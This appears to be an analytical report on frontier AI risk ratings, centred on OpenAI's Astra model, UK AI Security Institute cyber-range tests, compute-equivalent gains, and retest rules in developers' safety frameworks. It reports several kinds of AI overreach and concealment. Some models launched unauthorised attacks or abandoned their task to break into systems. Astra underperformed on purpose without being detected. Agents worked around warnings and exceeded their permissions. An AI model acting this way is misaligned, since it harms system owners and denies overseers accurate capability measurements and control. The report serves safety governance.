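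OpenAI never had to fully apply its rule about halting development. In August, Astra's Critical rating was only a possibility, and the company paused some work while continuing smaller training runs under stricter controls. On August 18 it still described the update to its framework as future work. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had written the new safety requirements and, on August 28, restarted its largest training run. OpenAI therefore took no more than 25 days to define the requirements for a Critical model and judge that Astra met them, while a product was waiting for release.

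### The UK institute's test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, is the best outside check on the rating. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, and the design had passed a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

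GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

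The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack, and the public version of Astra should refuse to try.

Eleven successes in eleven runs suggest a true success rate above about 76 percent on this network, because a lower rate would produce eleven straight successes less than one time in twenty. But repeated runs on a single network can't show that a model could break into many different ones. The result fits the other description of Critical better, since the models got through a well-protected network without human help. The institute had first seen a model complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, and it described the new results as a rapid advance since then.

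Sol's failure also supports OpenAI's decision to keep that model in the High tier, but it doesn't settle the July dispute, because the institute did not test the other, more capable model involved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### One company in every role

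There is a good case that the tiers worked. OpenAI acted within days of seeing the test results, before it released the model, and accepted weeks of delay and higher computing costs. The FAA, by contrast, took almost eleven years to re-rate its air traffic systems. OpenAI also announced its doubts before it was sure of the rating. In outside tests, Astra did far better than Sol, which fits Astra's higher rating.

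OpenAI itself rated the model, chose its safeguards, judged them good enough and sold the product. Boeing employees also made decisions about their company's product, but on behalf of a regulator that could overrule them. OpenAI's board could overrule its chief executive, but the board is part of the company.

Rating Astra High instead of Critical would also have saved OpenAI only a limited amount (C in the under-rating inequality, C > p × F), because a Critical model could still go on sale once OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. A Critical rating may even attract customers who want the most capable model. If the rating had meant a year's delay, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to avoid it. Most of the money at stake therefore depended on the judgement about safeguards, and an honest rating is only weak evidence that this judgement was sound.

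The December test can't answer that question, because it measured Astra with its cyber safeguards off. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time instead of doing its assigned task, and Astra never did. But on September 28 the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. On September 9, OpenAI had added a note to its system card saying that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

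The institute had also examined how easy Astra was to monitor, and OpenAI included the findings in the system card. But testing time was short, and the institute could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent on long tasks with tools. Monitoring matters most in those conditions. The auditors that OpenAI has agreed to hire could run such tests on future models if the company gives them enough time before each release.

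## AI models that become more capable after they are rated

OpenAI put Astra in its highest cyber tier before releasing it, but the company's tests showed only what Astra did with the prompts, tools and amounts of computing power that testers gave it. A model can become more capable after its rating, even if its weights never change, because users keep finding better prompts and tools and giving it more computing power. Similarly, a dam becomes more dangerous when people build houses below it. People outside the company often make these improvements, and the developer may not hear about them.

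### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on improvements that people make to a model after its main training. The results came from tests with different scoring, so the researchers converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

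To calculate it, take a model trained with C operations, add the improvement and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the number of operations needed to train an unimproved model that reaches the same score. The gain is

C′ ÷ C.

Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations scores 60 percent on a test, and new agent software raises its score to 70 percent. If a model without the software would need 2 × 10^25 training operations to score 70 percent, the software's gain is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. On this test, the model now performs like one above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, although it was trained with less than half that amount.

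Researchers rarely have an unimproved model with exactly the right score, so they have to interpolate. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, 200 times as much training compute raised a score on a mathematics test by 20 points, while a better way of choosing among a model's answers raised it by 8. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

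The formula becomes unreliable when extra compute barely raises the score. If the extra compute had added only 2 points instead of 20, the gain would have been 200^4, or 1.6 billion, a figure that reflects the test more than the improvement. Davidson and colleagues got a figure of 1.2 million for one pair of methods on a mathematics test, and considered some of the estimates from that calculation implausibly high.

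Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1 percent of the original compute. The typical gain may be lower in practice, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best. Many gains are also limited to certain tasks, as when a calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with chemistry.

### Getting more from a finished model

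A better prompt is the cheapest way to improve a model. In the 2023 review, asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training compute would have. Each answer took about ten times as much computing, however. Davidson and colleagues thought they had overestimated the gain, because the large model in their comparison had too little training for its size. Asking for step-by-step reasoning probably adds little to newer models, because their developers train them to reason before they answer.

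Learning to use tools can help a small model outperform a much larger one. Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took more than 20 times as much computation to train as the smaller model, and teaching the smaller model to use tools added about 0.1 percent to that model's training computation.

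Agent software lets a model work through a problem in stages, test what it has written and learn from its failures. With one such program, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 outperformed its successor, GPT-4, on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that achieving the same gain through training would take more than 10 times as much training computing. GPT-3.5 needed no new training, but the program used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

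Users can also train a model further if they have its weights or if the developer offers this as a service. In one experiment, models wrote and solved their own programming puzzles, a computer checked the solutions, and researchers trained the models on the correct ones. This improved the smallest model more than switching to a model with 22 times the training compute would have. The extra training used about 0.04 percent as much compute as the original training. Further training changes the weights, but the developer's rating covers the version it released, and the new version may go unrated.

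New products often combine several of these improvements. By 2023, researchers had connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and laboratory robots. Given a single instruction, the system could plan a chemical synthesis and write the code for the robots to carry it out. A compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated for this system, because no amount of extra training would let a model carry out physical experiments without robots.

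The combined effect of such gains is hard to estimate. If a 20-fold gain from a tool and a 10-fold gain from an agent program multiplied, the result would be a 200-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true combined gain is much lower when both help with the same task, but they had too little data to check.

### The same model with a larger budget

The best recent measurements concern computing time per task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models' performance on the same tasks with small and large token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model was 80 percent reliable on cyber tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it was equally reliable on tasks that take an expert about 4 hours. For the best models, the same increase in budget raised the task length from roughly 2 hours to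 14.

Tests with low token budgets underestimate a model's ability, especially on long tasks. An agent typically needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week, so a low budget runs out partway through the longest tasks. One of the institute's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

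A user can get this extra ability by paying for more tokens. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no particular technical skill required of the person running the model. The gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical, arguing that returns diminish and that training compute still limits what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's findings partly agree. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to a model's success rate, so returns diminish even without a plateau, and the second million tokens helps as much as the next two million together. The two sources disagree about how far the gains continue, which seems to depend on the task.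 Extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a test of health advice, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's performance may also appear to plateau because the testers' rules gave it no good way to use extra computing. The paper recommends reporting ability as a curve over a range of budgets. A rating based on a single budget should at least include the budget, so that others know when someone has exceeded it. A model may also underperform in tests on purpose, as Astra did without detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

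Sometimes the developer changes the model but keeps the name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The later version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute warned that such jumps in capability don't always come with a new release. A rating based on the first tests would have been too low for the later version.

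### What makes a developer test again

Developers' frameworks call for new tests after a set time, a measured increase in ability or a change in the product. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects the relevant clauses as they stood in December 2025. This table lists them alongside Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules from 2026.

| Framework | Time limit | Other triggers |
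|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (since replaced) | six months of better elicitation | fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no fixed interval | significant change in how people can use a model |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | no fixed interval | new version with materially greater ability |
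| Microsoft | six months | stages of training and release |
| Naver | three months, as a goal | sixfold rise in performance |
| Amazon | no fixed interval | major update that could add ability |
| EU code of practice | six months, for a company's most capable models | reason to doubt the case for accepting the risk |

Effective compute measures improvements in training methods as well as increases in computing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used tests at fixed intervals to account for improvements in elicitation only because the company had no good way to measure them. This was a sensible fallback, since a fixed schedule prompts a test even when nobody has noticed a change.

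Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test its models every three months, and also when their performance rises sixfold. The sixfold trigger would rarely matter. If performance means the length of task a model can complete, and this doubles every 4.7 months, a sixfold rise takes about a year, and the three-month schedule would have prompted four tests by then.

Short intervals between tests can leave too little time to do them well. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In its first year, the company finished one set three days late because staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. A developer that tests often but leaves out such techniques may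 underestimate its model's capabilities each time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model between regular Risk Reports. For some models used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic decides that they pose significantly greater risks. Neither rule applies when outsiders find a way to make an old model much more capable. The next regular report should cover that change, since it includes older models, but the policy doesn't limit how old the report's test results can be.

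The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, can also fail to cover a model that becomes more capable after release. It requires six-monthly report updates only for a company's most capable models, so an older model can stop getting them while people are still using it. The company must also update its report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, but this depends on someone noticing the change. California's SB 53 requires a new summary of risks for a new or substantially modified model, but not when a model becomes more capable only because users write better prompts.

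OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to dealing with new uses. It covers significant new features, permission to train a model further and the release of a model's weights, if these changes make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI decides whether they do, much as cloud companies that sell to the US government decide which of their own changes are significant.

### Setting the alarm below the threshold

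A safety buffer is a gap between the score that prompts action and the level that would be dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds one into its early-warning tests. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and sets alert thresholds below them. An alert means the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

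If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of a set of attack tasks, and the company expects a rated model to gain up to 15 percentage points between assessments, the alert should be set at 35 percent to leave a large enough buffer. The alert has to be lower if assessments become less frequent or progress speeds up. Google DeepMind allows for testing more often or changing the alert if progress makes the buffer too small.

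The company can also raise the alert threshold after a model triggers it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. But the company makes this choice when a higher rating has become likely, and the published framework gives no numbers that would let outsiders check the decision.

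The buffer also has to cover improvements that other people make. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities, and that its tests should be conservative for that reason. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than Google itself. Yet it fully reassesses a model only when a new version has materially greater ability, in a way that could undermine the case for releasing it. A better agent program built by outsiders doesn't create a new version, so the company would have to learn of it from outside tests or from monitoring how people use the model.

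A buffer is useful only if testers can measure how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but in one area of risk the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It admitted that its techniques could not predict the distance with confidence, and relied on observation and rough estimates. Meta's framework is vaguer. It mentions the tools attackers might use and the possibility that AI research will produce new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised the mention of new tools but scored the framework 25 percent on how it accounts for later improvements, partly because it doesn't explain what testers do about them.

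### Always-on agents built on Astra

On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched dots, which are agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. A dot follows up on work without being asked, hands tasks to other agents and has a new setting for how long it should keep working. Dots still run on Astra, so the launch is a good test of what happens to a rating when only the product changes.

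OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's safety report and ran many new tests of the agent's behaviour. Testers sent dots 16,600 malicious emails among a larger number of harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. They also gave Astra simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to one year. The model kept trying to get around a warning in 17.2 percent of runs with the four-minute deadline and 15.0 percent with the one-year deadline. This small drop may not be an improvement, because Astra did less work under the longest deadline.

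Dots exceeded their permissions more often in longer sequences of tasks. They did so in 8.6 percent of samples when there were five other tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. None of these cases was severe. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14 percent. Mistakes may therefore build up as an agent keeps working, though the difference could be due to chance.

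The appendix contains no new test results for dangerous abilities. It carries over Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity and its High rating for biology and chemistry. The lack of new test results matters little for cybersecurity, because Astra was already in the top tier. It is harder to justify for biology, where a tier remains above High, and for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI had rated Astra below High. The appendix's section on abilities doesn't mention self-improvement, although an agent that works for long periods and directs other agents seems more useful for research than a chatbot.

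OpenAI had reasons to carry the ratings over. It pointed out that persistence and teams of agents were not new, and its framework calls for testing models with the best agent software available. If the original tests used such software well, dots may add little. But the same framework treats any single test result as the minimum a model can do. Repeating a few of the original biology and research tests with the new software would have shown whether the ratings still held.

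### Whether six months is short enough

The institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, or growth of 2.4 times in six months, from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper. If the older estimate were adjusted by the same percentage, the doubling time would fall to 2.9 months and growth over six months would rise to about four times.

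These figures describe progress from one model to the next, and developers normally test each new model before releasing it. A model that is already on sale improves for other reasons, one of which is that computing gets cheaper. In AISI's example, twenty times the tokens made tasks six times longer. If the improvement was even across that range, each doubling of the tokens multiplied task length by

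6^(1/log₂ 20) ≈ 1.5.

Suppose the price of a token halves every six months. After six months, the same money buys twice as many tokens, which lets the same model complete tasks 1.5 times as long. A review every six months with a buffer of two would more than cover that increase.

It would not cover a user who decides to spend twenty times as much tomorrow. That sixfold jump can happen immediately, so more frequent reviews would not help. The remedy is to test from the start with as much computing as a serious attacker could afford. The institute is working on how to find the lowest adequate limit by raising it until the model stops completing harder tasks. This could be expensive, because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the last. If testers can learn to predict the results of large tests from small ones, a cheaper approach is to run mostly small tests and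 save the large ones for models near a threshold.

Reviewing a model every six months is reasonable for gradual gains, but new agent software can arrive the day after a review, so developers also need to watch for new techniques and retest when a good one appears. Davidson and colleagues suggested that companies could use smaller buffers if they monitored how customers used a model and stopped dangerous improvements.

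### Copies that nobody can recall

That advice works only for models that run on the developer's own computers. If Anthropic or OpenAI gives a model a higher rating after release, it can block more requests, restrict access or withdraw the model that day. But some developers let anyone download a model's weights. The developer can't restrict or withdraw a downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. METR notes that safeguards on a model's use are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

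The correction lag never ends for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, because a higher rating can't add the right tier's safeguards to them. Raising the rating can still alert potential victims, lead hosting companies to drop the model and prevent the developer from releasing a similar one.

The buffer for a downloadable model therefore has to cover its whole useful life. Under the same assumption about prices, two years of cheaper computing would make the tasks it can complete about five times longer, versus 1.5 times over one review interval. This estimate leaves out better software and further training, which users of downloaded models can apply without anyone's permission. OpenAI's framework accounts for part of the problem by calling for testers to train a model further if the company plans to release its weights.

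Running a capable model still costs money. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that if performance depends more on computing at the time of use, securing the weights becomes somewhat less valuable. A thief or a downloader with one ordinary computer would get much less out of a model than a company with a data centre. But the expense of running a model gives less protection as prices fall, and it might not stop a well-funded attacker.

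Downloadable models also limit what a correct rating of a closed model can achieve. If the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months, a company that puts strict safeguards on a newly dangerous ability keeps it from attackers for only about that long before they can download something similar. Attackers may get it sooner, without waiting for a new release, if more computing power or better software brings an existing downloadable model up to the same level.

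Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. The argument about added risk is sound for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. If a company publishes a model's weights because its risk rating was too low, it also makes the next company's release look safer than it is.
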